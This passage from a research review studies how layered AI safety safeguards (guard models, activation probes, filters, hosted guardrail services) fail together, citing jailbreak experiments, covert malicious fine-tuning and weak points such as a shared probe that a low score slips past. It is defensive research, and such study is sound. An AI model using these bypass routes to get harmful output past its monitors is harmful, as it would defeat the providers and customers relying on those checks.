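where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the agreement expected by chance. If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability a model gives to each option. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even between developers. They also had nine models judge other models' answers, and the judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves,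 with an average correlation of 0.84. Adjusting for the accuracy of the judged models reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65. If guard models have a similar bias, a guard built from the same family as the customized model may be too lenient with it.

Models whose errors are less correlated can still fail together about as often. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested how often pairs drawn from 15 models both accept the same false claim, using a probe to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates affected the share about as much as the correlation did.

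Choosing models for a pool by their behavior may work better than choosing them by brand. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models write by testing how well their responses compress together. Pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than groups of similar ability.

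Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations between models can't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three guards face four equally common kinds of harmful request. In one case, each guard alone misses a different kind, and all three miss the fourth. In another, each pair of guards misses a different kind, and no guard misses the fourth. In both cases, each guard misses half of all requests and any two guards both miss the same quarter, as if their failures were independent. But a quarter of requests get past all three guards in the first case, and none do in the second.

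Chen found a gap of this sort among 67 current models. The pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would be wrong on 2.3% of a set of 330 mathematics problems, but they were all wrong on 17, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). That count is small, and a wrong answer in mathematics is a different kind of failure from a harmful one. A provider that tests its customized models two at a time could underestimate their shared failures in the same way, so it needs to directly count the requests that break all of them.

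## Experiments on layered safeguards around one model

A second safeguard behind the shared guard helps only if it catches requests that the guard misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested this with seven safeguards around one small chat model, then repeated the experiment with another model.

### Seven safeguards and three questions

The main target was Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a model with weak refusals because nobody can measure how safeguards fail together if they hardly ever fail. They used an automated attack to try to get harmful answers to 100 requests. The attack had information about which safeguard was in place, adapted to it, and made about 720 tries per request. A different type of attack made about 24 tries per request. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each attack three times on every safeguard, and a language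 model judged the answers.

| Safeguard | How it works | Attack success, 720 tries | Attack success, 24 tries | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that Vicuna finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Anomaly filter | Blocks unusual surface patterns, without using a model | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads Vicuna's activations near the input | 75% | 21% | 15% |
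| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation vote | Has Vicuna answer four altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | Checks prompts and responses with a separate 8-billion-parameter model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The 720-try attacks on safeguards started from the results of the attack on unprotected Vicuna, so the rates slightly above 74% don't mean that a safeguard helped the attacker.

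Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Are the same harmful requests reachable past each safeguard, if the attacker can write a new prompt for each one?
- Do two safeguards fail on the same prompt?
- What gets through when the attacker faces the whole stack?

Suppose an attacker can get a request for poison-making instructions past a filter with one prompt and past a guard with another, but each safeguard blocks the prompt written for the other. The attacker can get the request past each safeguard separately, but can't get it past both with either prompt. The stack still fails if the attacker can find a third prompt that both safeguards accept. The joint-failure formula applies only when both safeguards check the same prompt, so a correlation from separate attacks can't be used in it directly.

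### The correlation with no safeguard present

Alotaibi and Ahmed first compared which of the 100 requests succeeded against each safeguard in the 720-try attack. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the failure correlation $\varphi$ was between 0.49 and 0.65. By itself, this would suggest that the safeguards share many weaknesses.

However, Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared the three attack runs on unprotected Vicuna with one another, and these agreed at an average $\varphi$ of 0.62. Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards exceeded that average, but by at most 0.026, which is less than the variation of up to 0.094 among the three estimates behind it. They therefore couldn't distinguish the agreement between any two safeguards from the agreement between two attacks on the unprotected model. The 24-try attack led to the same conclusion, although agreement without safeguards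 was lower, at 0.30.

Much of the agreement arises because Vicuna answers some harmful requests much more readily than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded without a safeguard, the average correlation for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this kind of overlap.

None of this shows that the safeguards fail independently. If two safeguards each let through 74% of requests and $\varphi$ is 0.62, both fail on 67% of requests, compared with 55% if they failed independently. Those extra joint failures reduce the provider's protection whether the overlap comes from the safeguards or from the requests. The control shows only that this experiment isn't evidence that the safeguards' designs cause the overlap.

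Apart from the guard and the perturbation vote, the safeguards made almost no difference to the 720-try attack, which may also explain the match with the control. Attacking an ineffective safeguard is much like attacking Vicuna again, so two such attacks should agree about as well as two control runs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether two *effective* safeguards would share weaknesses.

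The six pairs that include the guard had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, but such low values don't necessarily mean that the safeguards fail independently. When the guard lets through 3% of requests and another safeguard lets through 74%, $\varphi$ can't exceed about 0.10, even if every request that gets past the guard also gets past the other safeguard. The highest correlation, between the guard and the likelihood filter, is about as large as it could be.

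### Safeguards that face the same prompt

To find out whether safeguards fail on the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from their attacks on the seven safeguards and on unprotected Vicuna, then sent every prompt to every safeguard. The anomaly filter blocked seven prompts, the middle-layer probe 30, and the guard 786. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because both blocked nothing and passed on Vicuna's own answers. Testing the unprotected model on the same prompts shows that these two safeguards had no effect, which a provider that saw only the correlation might mistake for a shared blind spot.

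A safeguard can also block many prompts without adding much protection. The second target, Llama-2-7B, refuses harmful requests much more readily than Vicuna. On Llama-2-7B, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but almost all of them would have failed anyway, so outcomes with the probe had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model. The anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would have succeeded.

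Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found a similar problem in how researchers credit guards. They separated a guard's refusals from those of the model behind it. With the same guard, models, requests and judge, the guard's share of the refusals was 0%, between 41% and 45%, or 99%, depending on the test setting. In the 99% setting, the guard could read information that it wouldn't have in real use.

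When a provider tests a guard in front of the original base model, some of the refusals may come from the model itself. If the provider credits them all to the guard, it may overestimate how much protection will remain after a clinic or bank fine-tunes its copy. Testing the guard in front of a model with weak refusals would better show what the guard can do alone.

### What gets through the assembled stack

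Any safeguard in the full stack could block a request. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the full stack, a version without the guard, and four pairs of safeguards. They compared each result with a prediction, which was the share of requests that had got past every safeguard in that combination when each was attacked alone.

| Stack | Predicted from separate tests | Measured | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
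| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly filter | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Anomaly filter and perturbation vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. All six layers together let through 57%, an improvement on the 65% for the perturbation vote alone. But the separate tests had predicted 47%, so the improvement was less than half of what was expected. Multiplying the six individual rates, as if the safeguards were independent, would have given 14%.

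Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but randomness in the attack could explain much of it. Two separate runs against unprotected Vicuna each succeed on 74% of requests, but at $\varphi = 0.62$ only 67% of requests succeed in both runs. If two safeguards did nothing, their predicted combined success rate would therefore be 67% and the measured rate would be 74%, a gap about as large as the table shows for pairs. The prediction for six layers counts only requests that succeeded in six separate attacks, so randomness should lower it even more.

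Whatever the cause, testing the layers separately made the stack look safer than it was. On Llama-2, too, the six layers together let through 6.3% instead of the predicted 1.3%, which was no better than the 5.3% for the refusal prompt alone. A provider has to attack the assembled system to learn what it lets through. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that other researchers have already defeated a safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages one after another.

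### When one layer does nearly all the work

The guard alone let through 3% of requests in the 720-try attack, and the whole stack let through 2%. With 300 attempts on each, that difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Without the guard, the rest of the stack let through 57%. A provider that put this stack around 1,000 models would nominally have seven layers, but against this attack they would work almost like a single safeguard. If a faulty update disabled the guard, the share of harmful requests getting through would rise from 2% to 57% for every customer whose model resembled Vicuna.

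The guard was much weaker against the other attack. It let through 19% of requests, hardly fewer than the 22% that succeeded against unprotected Vicuna. More tries can't explain the weaker result, since this attack made only a thirtieth as many. The guard's 3% therefore depended partly on which attack Alotaibi and Ahmed used to measure it.

The refusal prompt showed the opposite pattern. It didn't help against the 720-try attack, which succeeded 75% of the time, but it cut the success rate of the 24-try attack from 22% to 7%, the best result of any single safeguard. A provider that had tested only with the longer attack might have removed the prompt as useless. This is the experiment's best argument for keeping varied layers, although the refusal prompt also caused the most false refusals.

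The most important layer can also vary between customers. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guards on safety rules from different fields and found large differences. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of violations in cybersecurity, 61% in finance and 23% in education. A bank and a school with identical stacks could therefore depend on different layers. Kang and colleagues also found that all 19 guards remained vulnerable to attacks optimized against guards.

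### False refusals

On 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful requests, Vicuna alone refused 8%, Vicuna with the guard 26%, and Vicuna with all seven safeguards 83%. The six extra safeguards more than tripled false refusals, while lowering the success rate of the 720-try attack from 3% to 2% at most.

Based on the separate tests, the full stack should have refused 60% of the harmless prompts, the share that at least one safeguard had refused alone. If the safeguards had refused prompts independently, the figure would have been 81%. They tended to refuse the same prompts, which should have kept the total down, but the full stack also refused 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. Random variation in the attack can't explain this, because the prompts were ordinary questions and the rate was the same in all three repetitions. Here the safeguards did interact. The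 refusal prompt and the perturbation vote both change what Vicuna reads, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the full stack refused 398, or 99.5%. The predicted rate was 90%, already far too high for a usable service. Both sets were difficult, and Vicuna refused 16% of the second even without safeguards, so these rates don't describe everyday traffic. They are more relevant to a nurse who asks the clinic's assistant about overdoses than to a patient booking an appointment.

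The calibration made false refusals more common. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the threshold of each filter and probe separately, so that each would block about 1% of general instructions, but the middle-layer probe then blocked 26% of the first harmless set. A threshold that rarely blocks one customer's harmless requests may therefore often block another's. A provider could instead adjust all the layers together to keep the stack's false refusal rate acceptable. That would probably let more attacks through, but the experiment doesn't show how many more.

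### How far the results generalize

Both target models have about 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, and all the attacks used single prompts. Larger models, long conversations and commercial safeguards could behave differently. Two types of attack are also a small sample, especially since the guard's results differed so much between them.

The grading was noisy. The grader changed its verdict 4.7% of the time when it graded the same answer twice. A second grader agreed with it on 78% to 87% of a sample of answers to the attack on Vicuna. In a sample made up mostly of difficult cases, one author judged 494 of 618 answers harmful, while the graders counted 402. Errors of this size can't explain the difference between 3% and 74%, but they could easily change the ranking of the six weaker safeguards.

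The correlations are also informative only when safeguards fail fairly often, so the method works least well for strong safeguards, and providers most want to know whether those fail together. Without protection, the attack on Llama-2 succeeded on only about 15% of requests. The three control estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, which is too wide a spread for a useful comparison.

### Rules and AI judges on newer models

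Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied safeguards that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the text of the action. The others were language models acting as judges, including GPT-5.5 and several recent Claude models. Yang gave them 1,119 labeled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

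The rules missed 13.4% of these and one judge missed 10.5%. Independent failures would predict that both missed 1.4%, and the measured figure was 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% should have missed 1.1% together, but they missed 5.2%. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P(\text{all fail})}{\ln g}$$

Here $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. For these two judges, $n = \ln 0.052 / \ln 0.105 \approx 1.3$, so they were equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers.

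Some safeguards sent actions to a human for review instead of deciding. When Yang counted those cases as misses, any two judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and all four together were worth 1.65. The rules combined with one judge were worth about 1.9 to 2.1 layers. Using judges from different companies helped little. GPT-5.5 paired with a DeepSeek model was worth 1.26 layers.

Yang also measured what a new layer caught after three judges had let an action through. Across the four possible groups of three judges, the rules caught 86 such cases in total and a fourth judge caught 22. A safeguard's own accuracy was a poor predictor of this contribution. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but stopped no additional actions that three judges had let through.

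These results partly support Dung and Mai's advice to look for techniques with unusual weaknesses. A simple blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of the dangerous actions, added only nine catches. The full set of rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a collection about cloud services and similar systems, which the rules hadn't been written to cover. On another team's collection, where every safeguard missed most cases, pairs that combined rules with a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

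Yang used a fixed set of actions, with no attacker adapting to the safeguards, and warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed's likelihood filter blocked every prompt in an older, fixed attack but none in the 720-try attack, which shows how large that effect can be. The near-independence of rules and judges is therefore good evidence about accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but not about determined attackers.

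### Combinations that worked better

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about layering. Luo and Han tested combinations of 15 safeguards and selected those that reduced attack success without degrading ordinary answers. Two small guards in front of the model reduced attack success by 90% on GPT-5.4-mini and 85% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five guards and a safety reminder in the prompt reduced it by 100% and 96%, respectively. The protected systems wrongly refused 1% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts near the boundary of what models refuse.

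The difference from Alotaibi and Ahmed's 83% has several likely causes. Luo and Han had already eliminated combinations that damaged answers too much, and their newer models refused none of the 250 prompts when unprotected. Most of their safeguards were also guard models, which leave the prompt unchanged and so have fewer chances to interact. The two papers' security results are harder to compare because Luo and Han chose attacks by how well they worked on unprotected models, which they acknowledge may miss attacks aimed at particular safeguards.

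Their results also show diminishing returns from adding guards. In tests on two older models, Llama Guard alone reduced attack success by 67% and WildGuard alone by 71% when checking the models' answers. If the guards' misses were independent, using both would leave about 10% of the original attack success. But about 16% remained, and adding two more guards lowered that only to 12%. These figures are averages over five attacks, so they give only a rough idea of how much the guards' misses overlap.

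A stack can also do little harm to performance because its layers rarely act. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) combined four safeguards that protect an AI agent's memory and tested them on harmless conversations. The stack caused no detectable loss of accuracy, but two of the four safeguards never intervened. This suggests that they do little harm on ordinary traffic, but the test did not measure how much protection they add.

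In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Anthropic paired a probe, which read the protected Claude model's activations, with a separate guard model. They averaged the two scores and set a single threshold for the combination, rather than letting either safeguard veto a request. On recorded attacks, the pair let through less than either safeguard alone. The scores of the probe and the guard were also less correlated than those of two guards, even though the training data came from the same source.

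This is better evidence for probes than Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, in which the middle-layer probe blocked 89% of undisguised harmful requests but none of those from the 720-try attack on Vicuna. Anthropic's probe read every layer and followed the answer as the model wrote it. People trying to break the complete system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, and none of their attacks got detailed answers to all eight target questions. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Averaging and joint calibration can thus avoid the build-up of false refusals that a strict veto causes.

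To save computing, however, the production system runs the probe on every request and sends only those it flags, about 5.5% of the traffic, to the guard. The system then averages the two scores for those requests. The guard can clear a harmless request that the probe flagged, but it can't catch a harmful one that the probe rated as safe. If a provider protected 1,000 customized models this way with one shared probe, anything that kept the probe's score low would get past both safeguards for every customer.

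## The record of shared components in deployed systems

Anthropic built its probe and guard for its own models. Cloud companies sell similar protection to the businesses whose models they host, and the companies' documentation shows how much of that protection their customers share.

### What customers share and what they can change

Amazon Web Services' Bedrock Guardrails covers base models, fine-tuned models and models on other platforms (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*). Google's equivalent, Model Armor, checks prompts and responses for applications on any cloud (Google Cloud, *Model Armor overview*). Microsoft applies its guardrails to all the models it sells through its Foundry platform except audio models, and doesn't list fine-tuned versions as an exception.

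In all three services, the provider supplies the models that detect harmful content, and customers control the settings around them.

| Service | What customers can change | Can they turn it off? | Who updates the detection models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrails | Filter strength for each kind of harm, and a choice of two tiers | Yes, unless their own organization enforces it | AWS, automatically |
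| Microsoft Foundry guardrails | Severity threshold for each kind of harm | Only with Microsoft's approval, for the main harm filters | Microsoft |
| Model Armor | Filters, confidence thresholds and filter version | Yes, except the filter for child sexual abuse material | Google, in versions that customers can postpone |

Different thresholds on a shared detector provide less variety than they seem to. Suppose a bank and a clinic use the same detector, which scores prompts for violence from 0 to 100. The bank blocks anything above 30, and the clinic blocks anything above 60. A prompt that scores 45 gets past only the clinic's filter, but one that scores 25 gets past both. A prompt that gets past the strictest customer's filter therefore gets past every customer's filter for that kind of harm.

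Layers of settings have a similar weakness. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes how an organization can impose a baseline guardrail on all its accounts, while departments and individual applications add their own. Every request must pass them all. The added layers help if they cover different kinds of content. But if they all use the same violence detector, a prompt whose violence it badly underrates will probably pass at every level.

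A mistake in the instructions may also affect many customers at once. Microsoft's guide labels the "High" setting the most restrictive, but it is the most permissive because, as the guide itself explains, it flags only the most severe content. Customers who trust the label would weaken their filters while trying to strengthen them.

AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 among the models that don't support this shared safeguard. A request to one of these models fails if it includes a guardrail but works without one, so a developer in a hurry might leave the guardrail out. AWS offers a separate operation that can check text for any model, but the developer has to build it into the application.

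OpenAI also applies shared checks earlier, as customers create their models. When it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it announced that its moderation service and a GPT-4-based system would screen customers' training data. According to its later developer guide, OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 safety categories and blocks any that fail too often. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi and colleagues demonstrated one attack that evaded data inspection, safety tests, and filters on prompts and answers. The GPT-4 model they fine-tuned with it acted on harmful requests 99% of the time.

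### How updates reach customers

AWS periodically updates the models behind its filters, and customers get the changes automatically, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. This makes it easy to fix flaws centrally, but a bad update would reach customers just as easily. AWS recommends that customers keep testing. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* says that choosing between the Classic and Standard tiers lets customers control when they adopt new capabilities. This seems to let them choose between two levels of service, rather than hold back a particular update.

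Google gives customers more control over timing. According to Google Cloud's *Set the filter version*, a new version of Model Armor's filters starts out as "Latest", for customers who want it early, and later becomes "Stable", the default. Customers who have fixed their settings to the previous Stable version can keep it for another 90 days before Google moves them to the current one. Customers can also run the filters in a mode that records what would have been blocked but lets it through.

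Google released version 3 on May 25, 2026, and made it the default on September 18. In between, customers on "Latest" served as a test group. But Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* show that the default changed nearly everywhere on the same day. Melbourne followed a week later, and Seoul kept version 1. For most customers, the change was therefore as sudden as an ordinary update, though better tested. Google can also make a version the default early when a serious threat requires it.

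Selecting a specific version doesn't always keep the filters from changing. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* records an upgrade to version 3's harm filters on July 20, while version 3 was still the "Latest" version. A customer who had chosen version 3 in June to get consistent behavior would still have had those filters change in July. The version setting also doesn't apply to the filters for malicious links and sensitive data.

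Before September, the default was version 1 in most American and Asian locations and version 2 in most European ones. This small amount of diversity across customers was probably unplanned, and the move to version 3 removed most of it.

### OneShield: separate policies, common detectors

In *OneShield*, DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe an IBM system that tailors protection further to each customer. They consider a single solution for everyone unworkable. OneShield has a set of small detectors, each for one kind of content, such as self-harm, hate speech or personal data. A separate component, the policy manager, collects the results and applies the customer's rules. One customer might mask people's names while another lets them through. A rule can also combine findings, for example by blocking even mild hostility if the text names a person.

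Customers' policies vary, but none can act on a message that the self-harm detector doesn't flag. IBM periodically updates the detectors with data from actual use, so a mistake found in one place can lead to better protection elsewhere. IBM typically runs five copies of each detector, which helps if a copy crashes but not if the model misclassifies a message. The policy manager and the service that coordinates the detectors each run as a single copy, so a failure in either could interrupt checking for everyone using that installation.

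IBM has used OneShield internally since late 2023, typically for thousands of requests a day. It also used OneShield's detectors to screen contributions to InstructLab, an open project in which volunteers submit training examples for language models. OneShield flagged 8.25% of more than 1,200 submissions (about 100) as potential violations, which human reviewers then confirmed. DeLuca and colleagues don't report how many violations it missed.

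On data from the same project, the self-harm detector caught every case, but 62% to 70% of its alarms were false. Real cases were so rare that even a false alarm rate of about 0.3% produced more false alarms than true ones. About ten reviewers could check the alarms because a submission can wait, but a patient using the clinic's assistant expects an answer right away. These figures show that IBM's approach works at a moderate scale, but they don't show whether separate policies stop a bypass from spreading between customers.

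### Official warnings and rules

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that widespread reliance on a few models creates single points of failure. A fault in one model can affect every application built on it at once, across healthcare, finance and education. Even models from separate developers may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways.

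The warning is about shared models, so applying it to shared safeguards requires a further inference. The evidence cited for it is mostly indirect. It includes Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, a philosophical article about arbitrary decisions by algorithms, a study of people whom several systems all treat wrongly, and a classification of possible risks. None of these examines a real safeguard failure that spread between customers. The warning is plausible, but it doesn't help estimate how often such failures happen.

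Bengio and colleagues also note that a company hosting a closed model can fix it for all users, but the developer of a downloadable model can't make users install an update. Developers of downloadable guards, such as NVIDIA, can't either.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, requires designers to consider common-cause failures and gives a method for estimating $\beta$ in the beta-factor model. No AI standard or regulator seems to require a similar analysis of shared safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe new requirements in the European Union, California and South Korea that mainly concern documentation, risk assessment, safety frameworks and incident reports. The EU's AI Act mentions backups as one way to make high-risk systems robust, but it doesn't specifically require developers to check whether a backup has the same weaknesses as the main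 system.

The closest existing duty applies to financial firms. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required them to assess the risks of depending heavily on one technology supplier. The bank might therefore have to consider what happens if its hosted guard goes down. The clinic has no such duty under this law, and neither has to find out whether two guards from different suppliers miss the same prompts.

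### Disclosed bypasses and repair times

There seems to be no public report of a single bypass that got harmful output past a shared guard on many customers' customized models. Each known case matches only part of that description.

- **Azure AI Content Safety, 2024.** The security company Mindgard reported weaknesses in two of this service's detectors to Microsoft early in the year and published them in October. Microsoft had strengthened the service by then, more than six months after the report. Microsoft's Foundry guardrails use classifiers from this service, but Mindgard didn't count how many customers' products were vulnerable.
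- **Stolen Azure accounts, 2024.** Microsoft discovered in July that a group was using stolen credentials from several customers to generate prohibited images, and sued in December. The misuse did involve several customers and a way around the safeguards, but it depended on the stolen credentials. Microsoft cut off the group's access without publishing a full repair time.
- **Chatbots from several companies, 2025.** On April 25, the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, described two bypasses that worked on services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others. These companies aren't known to share a guard, so the case resembles Knight and Leveson's programs, which failed together despite separate development. There is no common repair date.

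The lack of clearer cases is weak evidence that none have occurred. A successful bypass triggers no alarm, and a clinic using a model can't see what happens at a bank using the same one. Researchers who find a bypass usually test it on only one service, since testing it on other companies' products could break the law or the terms of use. Providers often fix problems without describing them. Google's version history, for example, lists better jailbreak detection on November 12, 2026, but not which attacks had worked before then or for how long.

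Incident reporting doesn't yet fill this gap. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines them mainly by deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and loss of control, so most guard bypasses wouldn't qualify. If 20 shared bypasses had occurred and each had a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that none became public would be $0.95^{20}$, or 36%.

The same gap makes it impossible to put a realistic repair time into the exposure formula for guards. The Azure case suggests that a weakness researchers report privately can take months to repair. A provider might well respond faster to a bypass in active use, but one privately reported case can't establish that.

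### CrowdStrike: a central update spreads a fault

Ordinary security software has a better-documented record. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon security software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks, so the disruption was worldwide. The file did not crash Mac or Linux computers running CrowdStrike's software.

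CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, traces the fault to a type of detection rule introduced in February. The rules had 21 fields, but the program that read them received only 20 values. Nobody noticed because the first rules of this type accepted anything in the last field. One of the July rules required a particular value there, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist and crashed Windows.

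CrowdStrike had an automatic validator to catch bad rules, but the validator and the rule were based on the same wrong assumption that there would be 21 values. They were like two programs written from one faulty specification. Earlier rules had worked without trouble, which gave CrowdStrike too much confidence in the process.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many that had crashed couldn't stay running long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file, often one machine at a time. CrowdStrike reported that 97% of its Windows installations were back online after six days and about 99% after ten. Measured until the last affected customer recovered, the repair took over a week.

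Customers could already delay new versions of the Falcon program, but not its configuration files, which went to everyone at once. Even a customer who stayed one version behind could therefore receive the faulty file. CrowdStrike later began releasing these files in stages and gave customers more control over them. Similarly, version control for an AI safeguard has to cover everything that can change its behavior, including its lists and rules as well as its weights.

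Central repair should work better for a hosted guard, because the provider can restore the previous version on its own servers while customers' computers keep running.

Staged rollout may work less well for guards, however, because missed harmful requests are harder to notice than crashed computers. Suppose a provider tries an update on a few customers who together send 100,000 requests a day, ten of them harmful. If the update doubles the false refusal rate from 1% to 2%, the guard wrongly refuses about 1,000 more harmless requests on the first day, and some users will complain. If it raises the share of harmful requests missed from 5% to 20%, the expected number of misses per day rises from 0.5 to 2, too small a change to tell from chance. To detect this kind of fault, the provider has to run a large set of known harmful prompts through the new version, though this won't reveal a weakness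 to attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

Staging also delays good updates. If a provider sends the fix for a bypass to 1,000 customers in five equal groups, two days apart, the delay adds 4,000 customer-days of exposure compared with updating everyone at once. Releasing routine changes slowly and urgent fixes quickly therefore makes sense, and Google's policy allows it. The risk is that urgent fixes get the least testing. CrowdStrike's faulty file belonged to a category designed for rapid response to new threats.

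### Cryptography: a replacement already exists

When a weakness has no quick patch, users need an alternative to switch to. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, did not disclose the algorithms or their methods, and said the public faced no immediate threat.

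The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use and that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed it as new and valid. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards.

The two companies say those newer standards aren't affected. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began looking for them in 2016, because future quantum computers might break the older methods, and published the first three in August 2024. Replacements were therefore already available when a different threat appeared.

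NIST had also made plans in case a replacement failed. One of its new digital signature standards is a backup for another and relies on different mathematics. In March 2025 it also selected a backup method for exchanging encryption keys. This is forced diversity in Littlewood and Strigini's sense, except that the backup can stay unused until someone needs it.

Switching takes time even when a replacement exists. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their deadlines forward to the first half of 2027, which could still be almost seven months away. Nobody can update the rest of the internet centrally, because the old algorithms are built into many products with different owners. Secrecy protects those owners only until someone else finds the weaknesses, and two companies had already found such weaknesses separately.

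A provider of customized models could prepare in a similar way by keeping a second guard in reserve, built on a different base model and trained on different data. If someone bypassed the main guard, the provider could switch all 1,000 customers to the reserve within hours instead of leaving them exposed while it trained a fix. This would be much faster than replacing cryptography because the provider controls the servers. But the switch would suddenly change the guard for every customer and might cause new false refusals, so the provider would have to test the reserve guard on customers' ordinary requests beforehand.

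It is harder to know whether a reserve guard would be unaffected. Cryptographers can define exactly what it means to break an algorithm and study whether an attack on one applies to another, but they can still be badly wrong about a candidate. In 2022, researchers broke SIKE, a method that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on a single processor core.

Guard models can't be analyzed as precisely. If bypasses transfer between guards as readily as they did between the chat models Chang and colleagues compared, many bypasses of the main guard would also work on the reserve. Before deciding whether to switch, the provider can test the reserve against each bypass it learns about and altered versions of that bypass.

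## Measured costs of diversity and extra layers

A reserve guard uses almost no computing power until the provider switches to it, but engineers still have to build it, test it and keep it up to date. A second guard that checks every request needs that work too, and it also uses computing power, can delay answers and wrongly refuses some harmless requests. Researchers have measured most of these burdens separately, and some are shrinking much faster than others.

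### Computing per request

In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put one guard on the prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another on its answers, to stop it from helping with chemical weapons. They made both guards by fine-tuning a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In an automated test, the model blocked 14% of bypass attempts without the guards and 95% with them. The guards added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

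Cunningham and colleagues later compared four systems, starting with their own version of the 2025 design:

| System | Computing, relative to the first system | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompts and answers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One guard that reads each answer together with its prompt | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
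| A small guard for all traffic, and a larger one for what it flags | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| A probe for all traffic, and a guard for what it flags | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

If the first system still added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the last would add about 0.8%. This conversion is rough because the guards and the protected models differed between the two papers. The weakness rates are also uncertain because they come from only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries.

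Most of the saving in compute comes from the probe, which uses activations that the protected model computes anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. However, the last system uses little compute only because the guard runs on about 6% of the traffic. A provider that wants a second guard to catch what the first layer misses has to run it on all the traffic, which removes that saving.

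### Refusals on real traffic

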